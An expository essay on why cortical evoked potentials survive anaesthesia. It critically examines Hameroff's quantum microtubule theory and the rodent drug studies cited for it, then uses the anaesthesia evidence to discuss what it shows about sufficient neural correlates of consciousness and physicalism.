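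Neurosurgeons began monitoring evoked potentials during surgery in the mid-1960s, according to Toleikis and colleagues. Spinal surgeons later adopted the method to supplement the wake-up test, in which the anaesthetist lightens the anaesthesia partway through the operation and asks the patient to move their feet. *Somatosensory Evoked Potentials suppression due to remifentanil during spinal operations* cites a survey in which the injury rate fell from 0.7–4.0% to below 0.55% after monitoring began, though other improvements in surgery may explain part of the fall.

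A touch fibre from the leg runs unbroken up the back of the spinal cord to the lower brainstem. The signal crosses one synapse there and another in the thalamus before it reaches the cortex. Anaesthetics act mostly at synapses, so they have few places to weaken the signal.

Sensory monitoring can miss an injury to the motor pathways, which have a largely separate blood supply. Staff therefore often pass brief electrical pulses through the scalp to the motor cortex and record the response in the muscles. Leng and colleagues explain that part of this response occurs because the pulses directly excite the long fibres that run from the cortex down the spinal cord, and this excitation requires no synapse in the cortex.

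### Drugs that spare the signal

The American Society of Neurophysiological Monitoring recommends propofol with an opioid when staff record motor responses, according to *Dexmedetomidine Versus Fentanyl in Intraoperative Neuromuscular Monitoring*. Anaesthetic gases weaken both kinds of signal more than this combination does. *Effects of dexmedetomidine on evoked potentials in spinal surgery* reports that the gases have little effect at doses up to 0.3 MAC, but such doses are far too low to keep a patient still through surgery without other drugs.

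Devadoss, Babu and Cherian (2010), in *Quantifying the effect of isoflurane and nitrous oxide on somatosensory-evoked potentials*, measured the difference in 15 patients before brain surgery. They shocked a nerve at the wrist and averaged 300 responses for each recording. Every patient received the drugs in the same order:

| Anaesthetic | Mean height of the first cortical wave | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|
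| Propofol | 5.50 µV | 20.8 ms |
| 1% isoflurane | 3.23 µV | 22.0 ms |
| 1% isoflurane with nitrous oxide | 1.95 µV | 22.1 ms |
| 1% isoflurane again | 2.63 µV | 22.5 ms |

The wave shrank by 41% on average when isoflurane replaced propofol, and by 63% with nitrous oxide added. Clinicians commonly treat a 50% fall as a sign of damage, so a change of anaesthetic could cause a false alarm. The wave did not fully recover when the nitrous oxide stopped, so some of the decline may reflect leftover gas or the passage of time. The team had no waking baseline, so it could not tell how much propofol had already reduced the response.

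Even the smallest of these waves is easy to monitor. Averaging 300 trials would reduce a 10 µV background to about 0.6 µV, less than a third the size of a 1.95 µV wave. A surgical team can therefore call a signal reliable even after it has lost most of its height.

Evoked potentials survive anaesthesia in spine surgery partly because the team chooses the drugs, the stimulus and the amount of averaging to preserve them. *Effect of a Low Concentration of Sevoflurane Combined With Propofol* describes how motor monitoring became practical only after anaesthetists switched to intravenous drugs and engineers developed rapid trains of pulses. A clear response in an unconscious patient is therefore poor evidence that the brain's electrical activity in general carries on as before, though even one would show that the response alone does not produce experience.

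### Hameroff's argument

Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist at the University of Arizona, draws a much larger conclusion from these recordings. In *Quantum collapse holds the key to consciousness*, Hameroff notes that spine surgery yields "robust" evoked potentials in unconscious patients and asks what brain activity does disappear under anaesthesia. The argument runs as follows:

1. Electrical signalling across neurons' membranes continues under anaesthesia.
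2. Consciousness does not.
3. So consciousness depends on something other than membrane signalling.
4. That something is quantum activity in microtubules, which anaesthetics dampen.

Microtubules are filaments inside cells, built from units of a protein called tubulin. They help a cell keep its shape and serve as tracks for moving materials within it. In the 1990s, Hameroff and the physicist Roger Penrose proposed that tubulin units in neurons can enter a quantum superposition, a combination of several physical states at once. In their theory, orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR), a moment of experience occurs when the superposition collapses.

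Hameroff chose microtubules partly because of chemistry. Anaesthetic gases have very different structures, but their potency correlates closely with how well they dissolve in oils such as olive oil (the Meyer–Overton correlation). This suggests that they act in oily surroundings, and tubulin contains oily pockets lined with ring-shaped groups of atoms. In *Anesthetics act in quantum channels in brain microtubules to prevent consciousness* (2015), Craddock, Hameroff and colleagues used molecular models to argue that anaesthetics in these pockets would impede energy transfer between the rings. However, other proteins also have oily pockets, so the correlation does not show that anaesthetics act on tubulin in particular.

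### Light in isolated microtubules

In *Research Overview*, Hameroff states that the Orch OR theory would be false if microtubules showed no quantum optical effects under physiological conditions, or if anaesthetics did not dampen those effects.

In one version of the test, Aarat Kalra, Greg Scholes and co-workers at Princeton used light to excite tryptophan, one of the ring-containing amino acids in tubulin, and estimated how far the energy travelled along the microtubule. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* gives the distance as 6.6 nm without a drug, 5.6 nm with etomidate (15% less) and 5.8 nm with isoflurane (12% less). In a second experiment, at the University of Central Florida, microtubules absorbed blue light and released it slowly. Both anaesthetics shortened the delay, but a structurally related anticonvulsant that does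 not cause anaesthesia had no such effect.

The theory passed, but the test was fairly easy, because a drug that binds near a light-absorbing ring may change how the ring passes on energy, whatever the microtubule does in a living brain. Kalra's group itself suggested that the drugs alter the electrical surroundings of the rings. The anticonvulsant is a useful control, but it is only one drug. A more demanding test would compare many anaesthetics to see whether the more potent ones dampen the effect more. Ma and Wang (2026), in *Quantum theories of consciousness*, report that only computer models have so far shown this relationship. *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* lists a dose-dependent and reversible effect on a related optical signal as a prediction to test.

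The energy transfer was also much smaller in scale than Orch OR requires. It covered about a quarter of the width of a microtubule and lasted roughly 10⁻⁸ seconds. In Orch OR, the time before collapse is t = ħ/E, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and E is the gravitational energy associated with the superposition. The original version of the theory set t at 25 ms, about two million times longer than the energy transfer lasted. A later version needs a superposition lasting only 10⁻⁷ seconds, but it must span some 10¹⁵ tubulin units. Critics doubt that warm, wet tissue could sustain such a state, and nobody has shown one in a living brain.

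### Epothilone B in rats

If isoflurane causes unconsciousness by acting on microtubules, a drug that stabilises microtubules might make an animal harder to anaesthetise. Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this at Wellesley College in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*. They put eight male rats in a chamber with 4% isoflurane and timed how long each took to lose the righting reflex. After three to six sessions, they injected each rat with epothilone B, a cancer drug that reaches the brain, and repeated the test eight to eleven times. Two rats received a second dose. The people timing the rats did not know which injections contained the drug.

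Seven of the eight rats took longer after epothilone. The average increase was 69 seconds, with a 95% confidence interval from 37 to 109 seconds (p = 0.0016).

The study's weakness is that every session with the drug came after every session without it, and no parallel group of rats received only dummy injections on the same schedule. Rats can become tolerant to isoflurane with repeated exposure, so they might have taken longer in later sessions even without the drug. Khan and colleagues estimated that tolerance could add 2.5 seconds a day, or 40 seconds over 16 days, and concluded that this was too little to explain the result.

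The team's figures do not support that conclusion well. Tolerance would explain all 69 seconds if it added 4.3 seconds a day (69/16). The estimate was 2.5 seconds a day, with a confidence interval from −10.5 to 14.5, which easily includes 4.3. Four other rats never received epothilone. In pairs of sessions two days apart, they tended to lose the reflex sooner the second time, which counts against tolerance, but this estimate was also very uncertain. Over about 70 days, the same four rats came to take 69 seconds longer to lose the reflex. After a 41-day break and a new series of sessions, their times rose by 4.5 seconds a day.

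A few extreme values also contributed much of the effect. When the team removed eight outlying sessions, the difference remained significant, but its confidence interval fell to between 13 and 43 seconds. That range includes 40 seconds, the team's cautious estimate of the effect of tolerance. Epothilone B may delay anaesthesia, and a repeat with a parallel control group could settle whether it does.

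### A different result in mice

The closest follow-up used mice and a better design. In *Microtubule-modulating drugs alter sensitivity to isoflurane in mice*, Li, You, Martyn and their co-workers (2025) randomly assigned male mice, 11 or 12 per group, to receive a drug or saline for two to five weeks. They then raised the isoflurane by 0.1% every 15 minutes to find the concentration at which half the mice lost the righting reflex.

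| Drug | Effect on microtubules | Isoflurane needed after the drug | After saline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epothilone D | Stabilises them | 0.75% | 0.97% |
| Paclitaxel | Stabilises them | 1.05% | 0.98% |
| Vinblastine | Destabilises them | 0.74% | 0.98% |
| Morphine | Indirect changes | 1.16% | 0.97% |

If stabilising microtubules protects against isoflurane, both stabilisers should have raised the concentration needed. Paclitaxel raised it slightly, although little of it enters the brain. Epothilone D does enter the brain and is closely related to the drug used in the rat experiment, but it lowered the concentration by 23%, almost the same effect as the destabiliser had.

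This is not an exact replication, since the mice received epothilone D every day for two weeks, whereas most of the rats received a single dose of epothilone B. The control mice received saline without the drug's solvent, and epothilone D also changed the acidity and carbon dioxide level of the blood. Still, the result contradicts the simple prediction. Published accounts tend to obscure this. Michael Wiest, who led the rat study, and Puniani write in *Conscious active inference II* (2025) that the mouse study "dramatically confirmed" that such drugs interact with isoflurane, which is true only because the claim does not specify the direction of the interaction. Ma and Wang state that Li's group "broadly replicated" the rat result, which is misleading for epothilone D. They also call for preregistered experiments in independent laboratories.

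Evidence from patients is also mixed. Khan and colleagues cite a study of breast cancer surgery in which women who had received taxanes, the family of stabilisers that includes paclitaxel, needed more opioid and had a larger rise in blood pressure at the first cut, but did not need more anaesthetic.

### Ordinary explanations

If epothilone B does delay anaesthesia, the effect could have a classical explanation, which the rat paper itself describes. Neurons use microtubules to carry supplies to their synapses, including the parts from which they make the small sacs that release transmitter. Interference with this transport could weaken synaptic transmission and reduce brain activity. *Macroscopic quantum effects in the brain*, which is sympathetic to quantum theories, also describes this route. This possibility weakens Wiest's argument, quoted by Schmeidel in *Anesthesia study unlocks clues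 about the nature of consciousness* (2024), that the finding supports a quantum model because nobody knows of a classical way for anaesthetics to cause unconsciousness by binding to microtubules.

Khan and colleagues reply that isoflurane's known effects on transmitter release occur through other proteins and through mitochondria, which supply a cell's energy. That may be right, but epothilone could change isoflurane's effect even if isoflurane doesn't bind to microtubules. Epothilone could alter the supply of materials to synapses over several days, and the same dose of isoflurane might then affect them less. Morphine also made Li's mice resistant to isoflurane, and few people would conclude from this that isoflurane works through opioid receptors.

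Experiments on receptors and channels give more direct evidence of where isoflurane acts. *General anesthesia and depth of anesthesia (DoA) evaluation methods in laboratory animals* reports that certain mutations in the GABA-A receptor reduce isoflurane's anaesthetic effects. In *Isoflurane activates the type 1 ryanodine receptor to induce anesthesia in mice*, researchers changed one amino acid in a channel that releases calcium inside cells, so that isoflurane no longer opened the channel but caffeine still did. Mice with the altered channel resisted isoflurane. Nobody has reported an equivalent experiment that changes tubulin's anaesthetic-binding pocket but leaves the microtubules otherwise normal.

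Supporters of Orch OR argue that no receptor explains anaesthesia as a whole. *The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction* makes this argument. Khan and colleagues cite a 2008 review by Eger and co-workers as ruling out any known receptor or channel as the single shared target. That review covered how inhaled anaesthetics stop patients from moving, an effect that arises largely in the spinal cord. There may also be no single target. Ketamine and propofol have different main targets, produce different brain rhythms and may leave people with different experiences.

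The evidence that most plausibly points to a specifically quantum effect comes from xenon. Khan and colleagues cite a study in which forms of xenon with nuclear spin, a magnetic property of the nucleus, were weaker anaesthetics in mice than forms without it. The two kinds are almost identical chemically. Ma and Wang note that such a difference could come from reactions between pairs of molecules with unpaired electrons or from ordinary differences in how the gases bind, and neither explanation requires microtubules.

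### The step that fails

The first premise of Hameroff's argument is true only if it means that some membrane signalling continues under anaesthesia. The early wave from a nerve shock is a small part of the brain's electrical activity, and other parts change greatly. Slow waves replace the waking rhythms, and late and widespread responses to flashes and clicks often weaken or disappear. The third step does not follow from this limited premise, because consciousness could depend on the kinds of membrane signalling that anaesthesia disrupts.

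Hameroff could accept these changes and reply that microtubules cause them, since Orch OR holds that microtubules help to control when neurons fire. But if anaesthetics dampen the microtubules in every neuron, his theory also has to explain why the response to a nerve shock survives while other responses fail. The obvious answer is that only some membrane signals depend on the dampened process. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on membrane signalling can draw the same distinction without mentioning microtubules.

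The fourth step would need separate support even if the third were sound, because anaesthesia suppresses many things besides the proposed quantum states. Kordas describes experiments in which several anaesthetics suppressed calcium signals in astrocytes, a type of non-neuronal brain cell, while neurons still responded to touches on the whiskers. By Hameroff's method of looking for what anaesthesia suppresses, astrocyte signalling would be as good a candidate as microtubules.

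## What kind of sufficiency the results rule out

Hameroff jumps from some membrane signals to all of them, and the same jump is easy to make with "cortical activity". An early response in one area can survive anaesthesia while much else in the cortex changes, so whether its survival refutes a claim that cortical activity is sufficient for consciousness depends on which activity the claim is about.

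A type of brain activity N is sufficient for an experience E within a range of cases if every case in that range that has N also has E. A counterexample is therefore a case in the range that has N but lacks E. Someone defending the claim of sufficiency can reply that the activity was not really N, that the subject did have the experience, or that the case lies outside the range.

Suppose a vertical line appears in front of a monkey, and V1 neurons that respond most strongly to vertical lines fire a burst 40 ms later. For simplicity, suppose also that the burst is identical whether the monkey is awake or anaesthetised, and that the anaesthetised monkey does not see the line. This case has a different implication for each of four claims about sufficiency.

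| Claim | Is the anaesthetised monkey a counterexample? |
|---|---|
| Any cortical activity is enough for some experience | Yes, if the monkey has no experience at all |
| A V1 response to the line is enough for seeing the line | Yes, even if the monkey is dreaming of something else |
| That response is enough when certain background conditions hold | Only if those conditions hold under anaesthesia |
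| The total state of the brain is enough | No, because the total state has changed |

### Claims without conditions

Hardly anyone believes that cortical activity of any kind is enough for experience. Researchers can test this claim without a stimulus, because an anaesthetised cortex still produces slow waves, but they need a subject who has no experience at all. An awake person who misses a faint sound is still experiencing other things, so only a state such as anaesthesia or dreamless sleep can provide a counterexample.

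This makes it important to know whether anaesthetised people are unconscious. Kulli and Koch raised the question in the title of a 1991 paper, *Does Anesthesia Cause Loss of Consciousness?* In 2008, Alkire and colleagues pointed out that some anaesthetics act on areas near the midline of the cortex and may stop people responding without necessarily making them unconscious. But they argued that consciousness must disappear somewhere between the loss of responsiveness and a flat EEG. If so, we don't need to know exactly where, because the cortical response to a nerve shock survives an ordinary dose of thiopentone and still occurs when the drug has flattened the EEG. At some dose, then, the response presumably occurs without experience.

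No recording from a patient with a flat EEG could rule out that each shock produced a brief feeling, but there is little reason to believe it did unless one already accepts that an evoked cortical response is sufficient for consciousness.

The claim about V1 is easier to test because the monkey only has to fail to see the line. Evidence from awake animals also counts against it. In *What is a Neural Correlate of Consciousness?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2000) describes experiments in which monkeys saw horizontal stripes with one eye and vertical stripes with the other. People shown such images usually see one at a time, and the monkeys pressed bars to show which one they saw. Many V1 cells that respond best to the unseen image fired anyway. In inferior temporal cortex, a higher visual area, almost all the active cells matched the image the monkey reported. In another experiment, V1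 colour cells followed a rapid alternation between two colours, although the two are consciously seen as one.

### Minimal sufficiency and background conditions

Chalmers defines a neural correlate of consciousness as a minimal neural system whose states are sufficient, under certain conditions, for the corresponding states of consciousness. "Minimal" means that no smaller part of the system would be sufficient. Without this requirement, the whole brain would count as the correlate of every conscious state.

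The conditions are needed because nobody expects an isolated piece of visual cortex to see anything. Chalmers therefore distinguishes a total correlate from a core one. The total correlate includes everything the experience requires, so it guarantees the experience. The core correlate contains only the processes that correspond to the particular experience, and everything else counts as background.

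Suppose T is activity that occurs when a person hears a tone, and K is activity that every experience needs. Hearing the tone takes both, so its total correlate is T with K, and its core is T. If an anaesthetic removes K, T can continue in a person who hears nothing. That refutes the claim that T is always enough for hearing the tone, but not the claim that T is enough when K is present.

Klein, Hohwy and Bayne (2020), in *Explanation in the science of consciousness*, object to treating K as marginal. They compare it to the oxygen a match needs to light. Striking the match explains why it lit now and not earlier, but the oxygen contributes just as much to the flame. In the same way, T explains why someone hears a tone instead of seeing a line, but that does not mean T produces experience and K merely helps.

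Whether anaesthesia provides a counterexample therefore depends on which conditions the definition allows. Chalmers proposes a normally functioning brain, allowing unusual stimuli and limited brain stimulation but excluding brain damage. Damage just beyond a correlate could stop it from having its usual effects without showing that it had never been a correlate. His list does not mention anaesthetics, which leave the brain's wiring in place but alter its functioning almost everywhere. On the most natural reading, an anaesthetised brain is not functioning normally, so a response that survives anaesthesia does not directly refute a proposed core correlate. It may still be indirect evidence against one, since, as Chalmers accepts, a failure in an abnormal brain sometimes suggests a similar failure in a normal one.

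Chalmers hopes that known correlates will one day help to show whether patients under anaesthesia are conscious. But if a correlate guarantees experience only in a normally functioning brain, we can conclude very little from finding it in an anaesthetised patient. We could not conclude much from its absence either. Fink (2016), in *A Deeper Look at the "Neural Correlate of Consciousness"*, points out that if a brain state is merely sufficient for pain, its absence cannot rule pain out, because another state might also be sufficient.

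### When the reply stops being testable

If "background conditions" means whatever else an experience needs, the claim that N is enough becomes empty. The retina's response to a line is also enough for seeing the line, if everything else that seeing it requires is in place. No experiment could refute such a claim, because whenever the experience was missing, a defender could say that some condition was missing too.

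Chalmers notes that when brain damage is used to test a correlation, choosing after the fact to count only the injuries that preserve it defeats the purpose. Likewise, the loss of experience cannot be the only evidence that an anaesthetic removed a background condition.

The reply is testable if its defender names the condition in advance and an experimenter can measure it without knowing whether the subject is conscious. Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness: here, there and everywhere?*, give examples of such conditions: a supply of oxygenated blood, activity in certain brainstem nuclei, and the release of acetylcholine in the cortex and thalamus. Anaesthetised patients normally have plenty of oxygenated blood, so a lack of it cannot explain why they don't hear a click. Acetylcholine is a better candidate, since physostigmine, which slows the breakdown of acetylcholine, woke most of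 the volunteers who received it during a propofol infusion.

REM sleep is a problem for the proposal that the early response in auditory cortex is enough for hearing whenever the cortex has enough acetylcholine. During REM sleep, cortical acetylcholine is high, people dream vividly and their auditory cortex still responds to sounds, yet they usually sleep through them. A defender of the proposal would have to add another condition, and each added condition makes the early response a smaller part of what produces hearing.

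Dreaming is also a problem for a broader version of the reply, in which the background is whatever makes a person conscious at all. A dreamer has that background, so a normal cortical response to a click that the dreamer does not hear would show that the response is not enough for hearing. Dreams under anaesthesia make it harder to rule out that any cortical activity is enough for some experience, but they can strengthen the case against a local correlate of hearing. Cecconi's team has planned an experiment with dreaming volunteers that would test this directly.

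Some of the best evidence that activity in primary sensory cortex is not sufficient for consciousness comes from people whose brains are working normally, so no drug can have removed a background condition. *Top-down mechanisms of anesthetic-induced unconsciousness* reproduces an example in which sounds activated the primary auditory cortex of awake people who did not consciously perceive them. A defender of sufficiency could still say that these responses were weaker than those to sounds people notice.

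Klein and colleagues would rather look for difference-makers than for minimally sufficient activity. Activity in an area is a difference-maker for an experience if changing the activity changes the experience, given particular background conditions. They compare such activity to a radio dial, which selects stations between 88 and 108 MHz on FM and between 540 and 1,600 kHz on AM. Turning the dial has no effect if the radio is unplugged, but this doesn't show that the dial never selects the station. For the monkey in the example, the useful experiment would be to alter the early V1 response while the animal is awake and see whether it reports a different orientation.

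### State and content

Chalmers also distinguishes the correlate of a state, such as being awake or dreaming, from the correlate of a content, such as seeing a vertical line. He requires the correlate of a content to represent that content. V1 neurons tuned to vertical lines meet this requirement at least roughly, and they keep their tuning under anaesthesia. In these terms, most experiments on evoked responses change a person's state to test a claim about content.

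Researchers have often studied the level of consciousness and its content separately. Bachmann and Hudetz (2014), in *It is time to combine the two main traditions in the research*, propose combining them as C = L × D, where L is roughly the level and D the content. Because the two are multiplied, the product is zero whenever the level is zero, however much information about the line remains in V1. If they were added, surviving content would be enough by itself for some consciousness.

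This formula still treats state and content as separate. In 2019, Aru and colleagues proposed that both depend on the same cells, the layer 5 pyramidal neurons, which take part in loops within the cortex and between the cortex and thalamus. They cite an experiment that measured calcium signals in the upper dendrites of these neurons while puffs of air touched a rat's hind limb. The signal was four times stronger when the animal was awake and still than when it was anaesthetised. When the awake animal moved the limb in response to the puff, the signal was 14 times stronger, mainly because it lasted longer.

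If they are right, anaesthesia may change the core correlate itself, in parts of the neurons that an early evoked potential hardly reflects, rather than leaving it intact and removing something else. The defender would then reply that the relevant activity was absent, not present without its background. Restoring the dendritic signal under a constant dose of anaesthetic would test this version too.

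Experiments in awake mice come closer to testing sufficiency. Aru's group describes mice that had learned to lick when they felt a faint touch on a whisker. When experimenters activated the upper dendrites of the layer 5 neurons, the mice sometimes licked even though nothing had touched them. This suggests that extra dendritic activity may be enough to make an awake mouse feel a touch, though it could instead have made the mice more inclined to lick.

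### Prerequisites, consequences and subtraction

Researchers can also misinterpret the activity that disappears under anaesthesia. A common method is to record brain activity with and without consciousness, subtract one recording from the other and treat the difference as the neural correlate of consciousness. Aru, Bachmann and colleagues (2012), in *Distilling the neural correlates of consciousness*, argue that this difference also includes prerequisites, which help to determine whether an experience occurs but are not part of its basis, and consequences, which follow from the experience.

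Neurons in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, are a good example of a consequence. Some of them fire only when a patient reports recognising a picture, so their activity seems to correlate closely with seeing it. But people who have lost this region can still see, and lose only the ability to form memories of what they saw. Aru and colleagues therefore regard this activity as part of storing the experience.

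They suggest producing the same experience in different ways and looking for the activity that remains constant. In an experiment by Melloni and co-workers, people tried to see images hidden in visual noise, sometimes knowing what to expect and sometimes not. A wave at about 100 ms differed between seen and unseen images only when people did not know what to expect. A late wave, the P300, differed only when they had to store the image in working memory. The most consistent marker of seeing came between the two, at about 200 ms when people knew what to expect and somewhat later when they did not. So the early wave was probably a prerequisite for seeing and the late one a consequence of it.

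According to the 2012 paper, which mainly concerns awake people, comparisons between states probably have the same problem. Awake people think, remember and form intentions as well as having experiences. When propofol abolishes a late frontal response, it may have removed the basis of hearing, something hearing depends on, or merely something people do with what they hear.

Subtraction can also hide activity that an experience needs. In the earlier illustration, hearing a tone requires both T and K. If T survives anaesthesia, subtracting the anaesthetised brain's activity from the awake brain's leaves only K. Subtracting the brain activity of an awake person who sees a line from that of an awake person who hears a tone leaves T but removes K. Neither comparison identifies the minimally sufficient combination. A V1 response that is identical in waking and anaesthesia would drop out when the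 two states are subtracted, even if nobody could see without it.

Melloni's approach could be adapted to anaesthesia. While keeping the dose of propofol constant, researchers have restored consciousness in people with physostigmine and in monkeys with thalamic stimulation. Changes that occurred with every method of waking would be better candidates for the correlate than changes that occurred with only one, although some might still be prerequisites or consequences.

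### The total state of the brain and physicalism

Physicalism is the view that everything, including experience, is physical or depends entirely on the physical. A common version holds that two people whose brains and surroundings were physically identical in every respect would have the same experiences. If B is the total physical state and E the experience, then

if B₁ = B₂, then E₁ = E₂

Under anaesthesia, the monkey in the example has the same early V1 response as when awake but a different experience. That response is only a tiny part of B. Anaesthetic molecules are attached to its neurons' receptors, and the rest of its brain behaves differently. MIT News reports that neurons that fired 7 to 10 times a second during waking often fired once a second or less under propofol. Since B₁ and B₂ differ, physicalism allows E₁ and E₂ to differ too. Refuting physicalism would require two physically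 identical brains with different experiences, and no experiment on anaesthesia comes close to providing them.

Narrower physicalist theories can fail. For example, a monkey that had the early V1 response to a vertical line but did not see the line would refute the theory that seeing the line is identical to that response. A physicalist could still identify seeing the line with different brain activity.

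The results don't favour physicalism either. A dualist thinks that experience is something over and above the physical, but may still hold that laws of nature tie it to the brain and so, like a physicalist, expect a drug that changes the brain to change experience. Chalmers thinks that in the actual world a brain exactly like his would almost certainly have the same kind of experience, but that it is arguably coherent to imagine the same physical processes without any experience. *The No-Report Paradigm*, a 2022 paper, notes that the word "correlate" is neutral between dualism and its rivals.

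These experiments therefore do not rule out the claim that the total state of the brain is sufficient for an experience, but that claim explains very little. Fink gives the example of hearing a chord at the opera. The listener's whole brain state is sufficient for hearing one note of the chord, but it is also sufficient for seeing the singer's red dress and feeling an uncomfortable chair. That state may also never occur again, so knowing it would not help anyone predict when another person hears that note.

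### Whether experience needs the cortex

A response without experience shows that the response is not sufficient. Showing that it is not necessary would take the opposite observation:

| | Stimulus experienced | Stimulus not experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Cortical response present | No conflict | The response is not sufficient |
| Cortical response absent | The response is not necessary | No conflict |

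Nearly all the evidence from anaesthesia belongs in the upper right cell. The volunteers who felt shocks under cyclopropane don't clearly belong in the lower left, because their responses disappeared only from scalp recordings and may have continued in the cortex.

In 1937 the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield argued that the indispensable basis of consciousness lay outside the cortex, probably in and around the thalamus. Surviving cortical responses do not establish this. If the cortex still responds when experience has gone, the missing part could equally be other cortical activity, such as feedback between areas or the coupling of dendrites to cell bodies. Even if the missing part were in the thalamus, experience might still need the thalamus and cortex together. Stimulating the thalamus wakes monkeys from propofol, but it also changes their cortical activity, so it does not show that the thalamus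 can support experience without the cortex.
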